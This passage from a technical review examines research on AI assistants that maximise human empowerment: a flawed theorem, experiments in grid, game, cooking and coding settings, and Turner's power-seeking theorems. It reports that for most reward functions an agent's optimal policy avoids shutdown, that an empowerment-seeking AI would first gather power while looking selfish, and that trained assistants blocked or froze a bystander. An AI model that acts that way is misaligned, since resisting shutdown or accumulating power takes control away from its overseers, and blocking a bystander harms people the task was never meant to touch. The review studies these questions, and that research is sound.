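Lemma B.1 holds here, but the theorem still fails because the reward includes a factor of 1 − γ. Each decision affects only one step, and this factor makes the reward for one step very small. At γ = 0.99, the values of her two options differ by at most about 0.0099. With β = 1, she picks the better one at most 50.25% of the time, so she acts almost at random. Averaging over the prior gives J ≈ 0.0008, and the right side of the inequality is about 0.0003.

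On the left side, an action determines the randomly drawn future state s⁺ only if the draw is from the next step, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise s⁺ is close to a coin toss. The draw therefore matches her action with a probability of 0.505, which gives 0.00005 nats of information. The discounted sum over all steps multiplies this by 100, so E is about 0.005 and √E is about 0.07, more than 200 times the right side. At γ = 0.999 the left side is more than 700 times the right side. The violation in this world gets worse as γ grows, although the theorem is supposed to hold once γ is large enough.

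The proof compares the limits of the two sides as γ approaches 1. Both limits are zero here, so the comparison gives 0 ≤ 0, which is true but doesn't show that the inequality holds for any γ below 1. If we let β grow with the horizon, so that the person keeps acting with a purpose, then β/e also grows without limit and the lower bound e√E/β falls to zero.

### From information to reward

Lemma B.2 is correct, but its printed proof isn't. Myers and colleagues assume that entropy falls most when one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. With 100 options and β = 1, however, one good option lowers the entropy by only 0.01 nats, while 34 good ones lower it by 0.12. That is still within the lemma's bound of (β/e)², which is about 0.135 here. The bound holds in general because the drop in entropy at β equals the integral of t × (variance of the chosen option's value at coefficient t),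 for t from 0 to β. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the drop is at most β²/8, which is slightly less than (β/e)².

Lemma B.3 doesn't hold. Suppose a person with β = 1 has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. She picks the better one with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

- The information between her reward function and her action is ln 2 minus the entropy of a 73–27 choice, or 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 nats.
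- Her expected Q is 0.731, and a random action would get 0.5. The bound with the random action included allows (0.231/e)² ≈ 0.007 nats.
- The final bound, without the random action, allows (0.731/e)² ≈ 0.072 nats.

Both are too small. We could replace the 1 in Lemma B.2's assumption with the actual range of the values, but the proof uses the average gain, which is usually much smaller.

The final addition also has a gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the ordinary inequalities for sequences of actions no longer apply when people react to what they see. For example, if a coin lands and a person then turns it over or leaves it at random, her action tells an observer one bit about the final side if the observer saw how the coin landed, and nothing otherwise. Effective empowerment counts this bit because it conditions on the states along the way, but the proof bounds effective empowerment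 by the information in the actions alone, which is zero here.

Lemma B.3 does have a sound replacement. For a Boltzmann-rational choice among k options,

ln k − H(a | R) = β × (expected Q of her action) − ln(average of exp(βQ) over all options)

The last logarithm is at least β times the average of Q, because the exponential function curves upwards. It follows that

I(R; a) ≤ β × (expected Q of her action − expected Q of a random action)

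In the example, the inequality holds, since 0.111 ≤ 0.231. It doesn't require a uniform prior, ergodicity or a long horizon. Rearranging it shows that the person gains at least I(R; a)/β compared with acting at random. In the corridor with two rooms, this lower bound is 0.02 and the actual gain is 0.04.

So the link between information and reward holds for a single choice, but only if the information is about the person's goal. Random choices also influence outcomes, but that influence brings no reward. An assistant can estimate effective empowerment by watching actions and outcomes, but it can't separate out the part that concerns the goal without some model of what people want.

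The two kinds of information coincide in one case, when someone pursues each goal without any randomness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that she then has no goal-blind influence, so all her influence is information about her goal. But this case corresponds to a very large β, and dividing by β makes the floor useless.

The repaired floor depends on the person understanding what her actions do. It is therefore consistent with the example of the rewired interface, which revealed the person's goal but never gave her what she wanted. Someone who keeps using such an interface as before isn't Boltzmann-rational, since her actions no longer favour what is good for her. An assistant that changes how the world responds to her can easily undermine that understanding, at least until she has learned the new rules.

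### A newer bound

A different route assumes that the person simply picks the best option she has. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, who include three of the authors of the 2024 paper, consider an agent with a repertoire of skills, each of which is a complete policy. The reward of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and, in the standard case, a variance equal to the number of states. Once the agent learns the rewards, it uses whichever skill earns the most on average. They prove that

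expected reward ≥ I(skill; s⁺) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

so the agent can expect a reward of at least about half the information in nats.

The bound holds in the two-room example. With one skill for each door and γ near 1, the information is 0.69 nats and the lower bound is 0.34, while the better of two independent normal rewards with variance 3 averages about 0.98. With eight rooms, the lower bound is 1.03 and the true value is about 4.3, so the bound gets looser as the number of options grows. Ji and colleagues found the same in small simulated worlds, where the bound was most informative when the agent had firm control over a few distinct outcomes.

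They stress that their result is a bound and doesn't rank situations. Their counterexample compares two reliable options with three unreliable ones. In a version with round numbers, the first situation has two doors that always lead to the intended room. The second has three doors, each of which leads to the intended room eight times in ten and to each of the other two rooms one time in ten. The two reliable doors provide 0.69 nats of information and the three unreliable ones provide 0.46. But the best choice is worth 0.56 standard deviations of the rewards with two doors and 0.59 with three. An assistant that maximises information would therefore provide the two reliable doors and leave the person slightly worse off.

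The gap can be much larger than this. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with continuous states, the information can grow without limit while the benefit shrinks towards zero, provided that rewards change smoothly across states. For example, a robot arm might be able to put a cup down at any of a thousand distinguishable points within the same millimetre, which gives about 10 bits of information that nobody has a use for. They also show that even with discrete states, the information can be as large as you like while the benefit is close to zero if the prior favours some states over others, as people's actual goals surely do.

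### Where the theorem stands

Ji and colleagues don't present their bound as a correction of Theorem 3.1, and no correction seems to have appeared. The most recent revision of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, from January 2025, contains the same theorem and proof as the version in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the theorem, with the same three assumptions, to argue that effective empowerment indicates how well a language model can pursue goals in general. To the extent that this argument relies on the same lemmas, it has the same problems. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* borrows the definition of effective empowerment but sets γ to 0, so the theorem wouldn't cover its programming assistant even if the proof were sound.

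Theorem 3.1 is stated for every β above zero, but it fails most badly at low values. Heitzig and Potham are more careful in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they note that their inequality for fully rational people stops holding as β falls.

Assistants trained to raise effective empowerment may still be helpful even though the theorem is false, and Myers and colleagues also tested their method on simulated people. But the theorem gives no reason to expect good results in untested settings.

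## Do assistants that raise human empowerment help in experiments?

Without a sound theorem, the case for assistants that raise human empowerment rests on experiments. These assistants have mostly beaten the alternatives researchers compared them with, but some of those alternatives were weak, and nearly all the users were simulated. Two of the studies tested these assistants with real users, 38 in total.

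### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues began with a simulated person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move. The person heads straight for a goal that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can move blocks into neighbouring free spaces. To estimate the person's empowerment, the assistant samples 1,000 sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different places where the person and the blocks end up.

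The rival assistants kept a list of candidate goals and updated their beliefs after each step the person took. These are the results over 100 trials when the person starts in the centre with a block on every side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
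| Infers it with every space as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Empowerment was slow but reliable. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither did anything useful before the trial ended at 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment then would have cleared the goal. A better-designed inference assistant might also notice that it was stuck, so the 50% success rate probably understates what inference can do. When the person started in a corner with only two blocks in the way, an inference assistant that treated every space as a possible goal already succeeded 90% of the time.

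Du and colleagues ran their test with real people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's commands and could override them. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the copilot used a rough substitute. It simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied.

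The copilot also earned an ordinary reward for landing at the flags. It couldn't observe the flags, but it had access to the player's last 20 commands and could learn to infer the target from them. The comparison copilot had the same reward without the empowerment term. The experiment therefore tests empowerment as an addition to goal inference, not as a replacement for it.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment term and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier, averaging 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale. Their sense of control was higher too, at 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players commented that the copilot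 steadied the craft but took away some of their control over moving left and right. This is a mixed result, because the argument for empowerment is partly about autonomy.

In tests with simulated pilots, the benefit depended heavily on the kind of mistake the pilot made. With the empowerment term, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, but fell from 38.4% to 37.3% for one that kept repeating its last action.

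The results depended heavily on the weight given to empowerment. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing the landing. A landed craft has nowhere left to go, so this is the same problem as with the assistant that keeps a person in the corridor to preserve her options. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and chose 0.001 because it performed best, which they could judge only because they knew the game's goal.

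A 2022 paper by Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques aimed to count a person's options with less computation. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), the assistant in that paper maximises the number of choices available to another agent, using only the states that agent can reach and not its actions. Leaving out actions simplifies the calculation, but a measure based on states alone can include variety that the person didn't cause, such as being carried to a different place each day.

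### Learning what a person can influence

Simulating random futures becomes impractical as the world gets more complicated. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the paper with the faulty theorem, also introduced a way to estimate effective empowerment from experience. Myers and colleagues call the method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It works even when the assistant has no model of how the world responds.

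The assistant first records what happens while it and the person act together. A neural network then receives a batch of moments, each consisting of a state and the two actions taken in it, along with a shuffled batch of later states. It learns to match each later state to the moment it followed. To do this well, it must learn how much more likely a later state is after a particular moment than in general. This is called contrastive learning because the network learns by contrasting the true match with false ones.

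A second network does the same without seeing the person's action. Subtracting its score from the first network's score cancels out how common the later state is in general, and leaves (up to a constant)

log P(later state | situation, both actions) − log P(later state | situation, assistant's action)

The average of this difference is the information that the person's action carries about the future. In the earlier example of two buttons that open different doors, the average is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit if the person presses each button half the time, and 0 if she always presses the same one.

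This difference is the assistant's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant to maximize its total reward over time, while the two networks keep updating their estimates.

When the grid had two blocks, ESR and the 2020 method ended up about equally good, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks (up to ten), ESR did much better than the 2020 method, which did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. A version of ESR that maximised the person's influence only at the current step, without looking ahead, did far worse than the full version.

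Myers and colleagues then turned to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players carry ingredients, fill pots and serve dishes. The "human" was a program trained to imitate recorded play. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | 2020 empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
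| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by between 21% and 40%, which shows that the learned reward does push the assistant towards helping. The comparison with reward inference is less informative, because the inference method did no better than acting at random in two of the kitchens and much worse in Cramped Room. We can learn little from it about whether good inference would beat empowerment.

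In Coordination Ring, for example, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the person puts an onion into an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, although another pot is nearly full. It follows the person's lead instead of finishing the dish closest to ready. Whether this is good assistance depends on whether the person had a reason for choosing the empty pot.

The method requires data on the person's actions and learns by trial and error with them, which is easier with a simulated cook than with a real one. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes might learn to exploit its measure of influence.

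### Completing the obvious code

In the programming experiment in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the assistant suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and then continues writing. Programmers are commonly frustrated when a long suggestion starts well but later includes a decision they didn't want and have to find and undo. The training method, Empower, is meant to produce assistants that stop before such a decision.

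Empower takes a finished program, cuts it at a random place and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold, which was about 80% in the simulations. If the next four tokens (words or fragments of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the first three together have a probability of 0.81. Adding the fourth lowers it to 0.73, so the assistant would learn to stop after three.

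The link to empowerment comes from a simple inequality. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that token:

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token)

When the next text is obvious, typing it involves little choice, so the assistant can write it without taking away much of the person's influence.

Predictable text carries little information, but unpredictable text may also be unimportant. A variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, so an assistant trained this way may stop for trivial choices as well as important ones. The method also doesn't measure whether the assistant increases the influence of the programmer's later actions. It trains on predictability, and the link to effective empowerment is an interpretation of why that might help.

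For training, the researchers used 4,138 competitive programming questions with solutions written by a language model, which also played the programmer in the tests. They evaluated three assistants on 554 problems and repeated the whole experiment with a different model as the programmer. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the final program passed every test. "Imitation" is an assistant trained to write the programmer's next 20 tokens, whatever they are. The last column gives the highest score among the comparison assistants.

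| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Imitation | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

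Empower came first in all six settings. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over imitation, but only one setting has a gain that large, and the average across the six is about 107%. Over the best baseline, the gain ranges from 10% (within the margin of error) to about 150%.

Empower also scored highest on a measure that accounts for the programmer's effort. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.999 raised to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing would score about 0.82.

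Some features of the simulation favour a cautious assistant. The simulated programmer can't change code once it is in the program, so accepting one bad suggestion can ruin the result. The programmer can also write at most 10 tokens in each of 50 rounds, so a program longer than 500 tokens needs the assistant's help. The comparisons didn't include the programmer working alone.

The same paper reports a study with 18 people, who could delete whatever they liked. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without an assistant, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

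Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) preferred the Empower assistant. The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted (9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9).

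The biggest change seems to be in how much text participants had to deal with. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made about 333, averaging 82. Each person therefore saw roughly 9,000 characters from the Empower assistant and 27,000 from the other. Because the Empower assistant made fewer suggestions, people accepted fewer in total, about 17 instead of 21. They may have liked it mostly because it interrupted them less.

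The study can't show whether the empowerment criterion caused the difference. The comparison assistant had no extra training, so practice on programming solutions could also explain part of the difference. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. By the paper's formula, a continuation needed an overall probability of only about 6%, which allows text that is far from obvious. The reported results cover preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not whether people solved the problem more often or faster.

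A more direct test of the measure is to estimate effective empowerment and check whether it rises with reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* does this for language models that carry out tasks on the web. According to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, it found that the two were "highly correlated". This is encouraging, but it concerns an agent's influence over its own task. A more capable agent will plausibly have both more influence and more success, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. The result doesn't show whether a person gets more of what she wants when an assistant raises *her* effective empowerment.

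### The person standing nearby

All the experiments so far had one person to help and nobody else who could be harmed. Yang and colleagues add a bystander, who shares the space with the user but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment with it than with some reference assistant:

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

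Both terms are discounted sums over a whole episode. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random.

Their Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which this happens. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's empowerment from then on and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Closing a narrow passage that only the bystander needs could be one. Let η be the discounted number of extra trade-offs the trained assistant makes, and let ε be the most the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. If η × δ is greater than ε, the bystander ends up disempowered.

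This calculation can count the same loss more than once, because the loss from each action includes everything that happens afterwards. Suppose an assistant first gives the bystander 3.5 bits and then takes away 1 bit at each of the next three steps, helping the user each time, while the reference assistant does none of this. If we ignore discounting, the bystander ends up half a bit ahead. But he stands to lose 3 bits at the first of the three steps, 2 bits at the second, and 1 bit at the third. Two of these losses are at least 2 bits, so for δ = 2 we have η = 2 and η × δ = 4, which is more than 3.5, and the theorem wrongly implies that he is worse off. Counting each bit only once would fix this, but the theorem would then show little more than that the bystander loses if his losses exceed his gains.

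The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of boxes and walls on a 5 × 5 grid, each with the user starting trapped. In each layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often a bystander ended up disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
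|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% figure is for goal inference. For assistants that raise empowerment, the range is 27% to 56%, and the difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowering assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

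The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another layout, the bystander began behind a box in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box alone because moving it never helped the user. The goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user, perhaps because his movements interfered with the goal they had inferred.

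The definition behind these percentages counts any loss of empowerment, however small. If the researchers applied it without a minimum size, chance alone could make an assistant with no systematic effect count as disempowering in about half of the layouts, so the 96% is much stronger evidence than the 43%. The percentages also depend on the choice of reference. In the corner layout, the assistant counts as disempowering only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. An assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as stuck.

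The estimates also depart from the definition. To measure someone's empowerment, the program tries each possible first action and then has everybody, including the assistant, move randomly until three steps have passed. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has put the boxes, but not what the assistant will do next. The assumption of random movement may also explain part of the low 27%. Yang and colleagues think the empowering assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that he would wander at random.

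An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, and the ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's. The sum weights both people equally, but that is only one option, and choosing the weights is a separate problem.

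### Disempowerment in conversations

There is also evidence from outside the laboratory about how assistants affect people's empowerment, in a different sense of the word. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They stress that this definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities".

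A person can be empowered in one of these senses and not the other. Someone who acts on a false belief may have as much influence on the world as before, so her empowerment in bits need not change. A person with very few options can still be empowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense if she understands her situation and acts on her own values. They found users who asked the chatbot for complete romantic messages, sent them almost word for word and came back for more. Such a user can still write her own messages, so her channel capacity is the same. But her *effective* empowerment might fall if she accepts every script, because her own choices would then hardly vary.

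Language models rated the conversations, since the researchers didn't read them directly. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%). Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. The ratings are also approximate. The model's rating was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale.

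In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This is a problem for using approval to check whether an assistant empowers people. It also makes the 18 programmers' preferences harder to interpret, although writing code is very different from asking a chatbot whom to trust.

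### Lasting choices and larger groups

None of these experiments follows a person for long. The bystander study uses a three-step horizon in 50-step episodes. The programming assistant doesn't plan for the programmer's later influence, and people used it for 15 minutes. ESR does plan ahead, and its short-sighted version did poorly, which suggests that planning ahead matters even on a small grid. But to help someone over months or years, an assistant would have to estimate how its actions affect a much more distant future, when the person may want different things.

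Hardly any of the tasks involve a choice that is both good for the person and hard to reverse. An assistant can usually move a block back, and a real programmer can delete a line. Landing the spacecraft comes closest, since the player wants to give up the freedom to fly around. In that task, the copilot with too much weight on empowerment prevented the landing. A proper test would give simulated people goals that require closing off most of their options, and measure whether the assistant helps or stalls. Testing whether one weight on empowerment works across many such goals would be especially useful, because an assistant that doesn't know the goal can't adjust the weight to it.

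The largest group in any of these experiments is one user and one bystander, both following fixed rules. Real bystanders would object, work around the assistant or get assistants of their own. Adding up everybody's empowerment also becomes harder as the group grows, since it requires knowing which actions each person can take.

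## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and how do they match the results on human empowerment?

The case for assistants that widen people's options is that options are useful for almost any goal. The same idea is behind a well-known warning about AI. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some means help with so many different ends that intelligent agents will probably pursue them, whatever they ultimately want. Critics replied that this projects human ambition onto machines. Turner and colleagues tried to clarify the debate with theorems. They fix an environment and ask for how many reward functions the best plan involves gaining power.

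### Counting goals at a fork

In a simple example, an agent starts at a fork. The left passage leads to one end state, and the right passage leads to three, among which the agent can choose. It can't turn back, and once it reaches an end state it stays there forever. This world has seven states: the starting point, the two passages and the four end states.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can get by rearranging its seven numbers among these states. If the numbers all differ, the orbit contains 5,040 reward functions. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. The rewards in the passages then don't matter, and the agent should head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states has the highest reward equally often across the orbit. Three of them are to the right, so going right is optimal for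 3,780 of the reward functions and going left for 1,260. The share is three quarters for any seven different numbers.

If an agent discounts the future, its reward in the passage also affects which direction is optimal. At γ = 0 only that reward matters, and going right is optimal half the time. At γ = 1/2 the passage and the end state carry equal weight. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, going right is then optimal with probability 67.5%, rising to 75% as γ approaches 1.

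Turner and colleagues use the word "most" in a special sense. They say right is better for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour right as strictly favour left. Ties are ignored, so this can hold even when most reward functions favour neither. For example, suppose a reward function gives 0 to one state and 1 to the other six. Its orbit has seven members, one for each state that could get the 0. When the left end state gets it, right is better. In the other six cases, an agent that cares about average reward can get 1 either way. Right therefore wins the count in this orbit by 1 to 0, although six of the seven reward functions don't favour it.

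The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward function, expressed as a probability distribution over reward functions. Shuffling the states then produces an orbit of distributions. If the distribution treats all states alike, as it does when rewards are independent and uniform, shuffling changes nothing and the orbit has only one member. A result that holds for "most" distributions in each orbit must therefore hold for this one.

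### From a swap to shutdown

The argument for *Proposition 6.9* relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left strictly better, then right becomes strictly better when the rewards of the two passages are swapped and the reward of the left end state is swapped with that of one end state on the right. The agent can now collect on the right exactly what it used to collect on the left, and left offers only what one of the right-hand routes used to offer. Each reward function that favours left therefore gives a different one that favours right, so at any discount rate, at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

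In general, the proposition requires that the futures open to the agent after going right include a copy, made by swapping pairs of states, of those open after going left. If no other action leads to the states on either side, going right is optimal for most reward functions. If the agent can't return to the fork after going left, going right also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions.

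The copy has to match step by step. If we remove the left passage, for example, the agent enters the left end state at once. Every route on the right still spends a step in a passage, so no swap turns the left-hand route into a right-hand one, and the proposition no longer applies.

*Theorem 6.13* gets around this by considering only average reward, which depends on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Suppose one side's long-run patterns include a copy of the other's, and no other worthwhile pattern shares states with either side. Then most reward functions make it optimal to end up on the side with more patterns. This result holds in the fork with or without the left passage.

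Corollary 6.14 concerns states in which the agent could stay for good. If there are at least two such states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make some other long-run behaviour optimal. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they model as a state that the agent can never leave. If the left end state of the fork means being switched off, staying on is optimal for three quarters of the permutations. With 99 end states on the right, it is optimal for 99% of them. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player has thousands of long-run possibilities. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most don't resemble the game's own score.

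The corollary only concerns where an agent ends up, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still cross it. The corollary also holds for *any* state the agent could stay in, including one where it has taken over the world. Shutdown is special because the agent can't reach any other state from it, so an agent that will end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether.

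### The same fork, faced by a person

Now suppose that an assistant decides which passage a person takes. If the rewards are uniform and independent, her expected reward is 1/2 on the left, which has one end state, and 3/4 on the right, where she can choose the best of three. These figures are also her POWER in the two passages.

| | AI with an unknown goal | Person with an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
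| What the number means | Share of permutations that make this side optimal | Average reward she can attain on this side |
| Left (one end state) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Right (three end states) | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The two figures for the right are equal only because the left has exactly one end state. If the left had two, the AI's figure for the right would fall to 3/5, but the right would still be worth 3/4 to the person.

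The theorems about POWER apply to any agent in a fixed environment, so they apply directly to human POWER. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the theorems imply that the human has at least as much POWER on the right as on the left. Open options serve most goals, so they are worth seeking under most goals, and a helper can provide them without knowing the human's goal.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques designed an assistant that maximises the number of choices available to someone else. They justify this by citing theoretical work on instrumental convergence, which they say shows that "for a large proportion of rational agents this will be a useful subgoal".

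### Average gains and majorities

The match is incomplete. An AI goes right if right is even slightly better for its goal, so whether right is optimal for most reward functions depends only on how many it is better for. The value of right to a person whose goal is unknown also depends on how much better or worse it is for each goal, which POWER reflects because it is an average.

Turner and colleagues prove that an action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In their example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly, the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

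These numbers come from a one-way row of three rooms. An agent outside can enter the first or second room, then move forward one room at a time and stop in any of them. From the first room it can still get the best of three, which gives 3/4, and from the second it can get the best of two, which gives 2/3. The agent should enter the first room for the third of reward functions for which it is the best room, but for the other two thirds it is a detour.

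Over a long future, the detour makes little difference to an agent's average reward, but an agent that wants the first room and skips it can never go back. The first room is best for a third of all goals, and having it available raises the average reward for those goals by 1/4 per step. Averaged over all goals, the gain is 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants should take her to the first room, although she would probably have preferred to skip it. An AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably skip the room too, even though going there would give it more POWER.

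The option with the higher average value may not be the one most people prefer, even when neither option requires a detour. Suppose a library is worth 0.6 to everyone, and a concert hall is worth 1 to 40% of people and 0.5 to the rest. The concert hall is worth 0.7 on average, but 60% of people prefer the library.

### Empowering humanity as a goal for AI

In the LessWrong essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) bases a proposal for making advanced AI safe on instrumental convergence. He argues that people will first need knowledge, health, wealth and influence, whatever they want in the long run. An AI can therefore aim to empower people without a detailed model of their values, and they will use their power for whatever they turn out to value. He considers this more robust than learning their values, because values change and errors in a model of them would grow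 over time.

He supports the proposal with four claims, at least one of which he says must be true:

- Instrumental convergence is false.
- An approximate drive for empowerment is of no use to an advanced AI.
- Such an AI won't learn models of itself and others.
- The difference between a selfish and an altruistic AI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

He thinks the first three are implausible, which leaves the fourth. A commenter replied that all four could be false. For example, an AI might estimate its own influence well using a method that works badly for people, who choose less consistently and want different things.

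In the comments, Cannell puts the idea mathematically. He claims that as the discount rate approaches 1, the plan that maximises a general measure of power becomes approximately the plan that maximises the person's true values. In the fork, the two plans agree on the first step for most values, because going right is best for those values and also maximises power. They differ at the next step. One of the three end states is best by the person's values, but the plan that maximises her power would keep her in the passage if she could wait there, as in the corridor with eight rooms. Greater patience doesn't remove this difference. The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern which side of a fork is better for a majority of goals, and they don't imply that the whole plans are the same.

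Several commenters object that the point of having power is to use it. Charlie Steiner expects that an AI of this kind would try to get him to hoard power, and would be willing to persuade or rewrite him into someone who wants it for its own sake. He compares this to rivers that all run into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. Cannell replies that the conflict arises only between short-term and long-term interests. He says the AI could learn people's short-term values and use empowerment as a stand-in for their long-term ones, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He also suggests giving the AI the same discount rate as people.

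Another commenter doubts that anyone could set the boundary between short and long term. If it is too near, the AI is short-sighted, and if it is too far away, the AI never lets people spend their money. The commenter cites Du and colleagues' copilot, which hovered instead of landing. Cannell answers that the game is too short for his argument to apply. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would empower the pilot most. That is true, but only because landing would then lead to further options. Cannell's answer doesn't help someone whose goal is worth having for its own sake but closes off other options. Adding learned values might help that person, but it brings back the problem of finding out what people want.

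The clearest case is someone who wants to die. The commenter JenniferRM asks how the AI would respond if she chose to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell concedes that his convergence claim fails for such a person, but argues that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway, because suicidal wishes come from suffering that the AI could relieve. Another commenter answers that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice.

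People may also want less power for themselves. One commenter suggests they may want others to have power, know that power would corrupt them, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typing error. To account for altruism, Cannell suggests empowering humanity as a whole, but he isn't sure how to combine the empowerment of different people. Nobody in the discussion answers the point about the typing error, which is a serious problem for the proposal. Channel capacity counts a button that destroys the sun as one more option. Installing such a button doesn't lower ordinary human POWER either, because that measure assumes a perfect chooser, who would never press it by mistake. Only a measure that includes a realistic model of human error would give the AI a reason to remove the button.

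Cannell also accepts that an AI with this aim would begin by gathering power for itself. Its early behaviour would look much like that of a selfish AI, so people would have trouble telling the two apart.

### How much the count can predict

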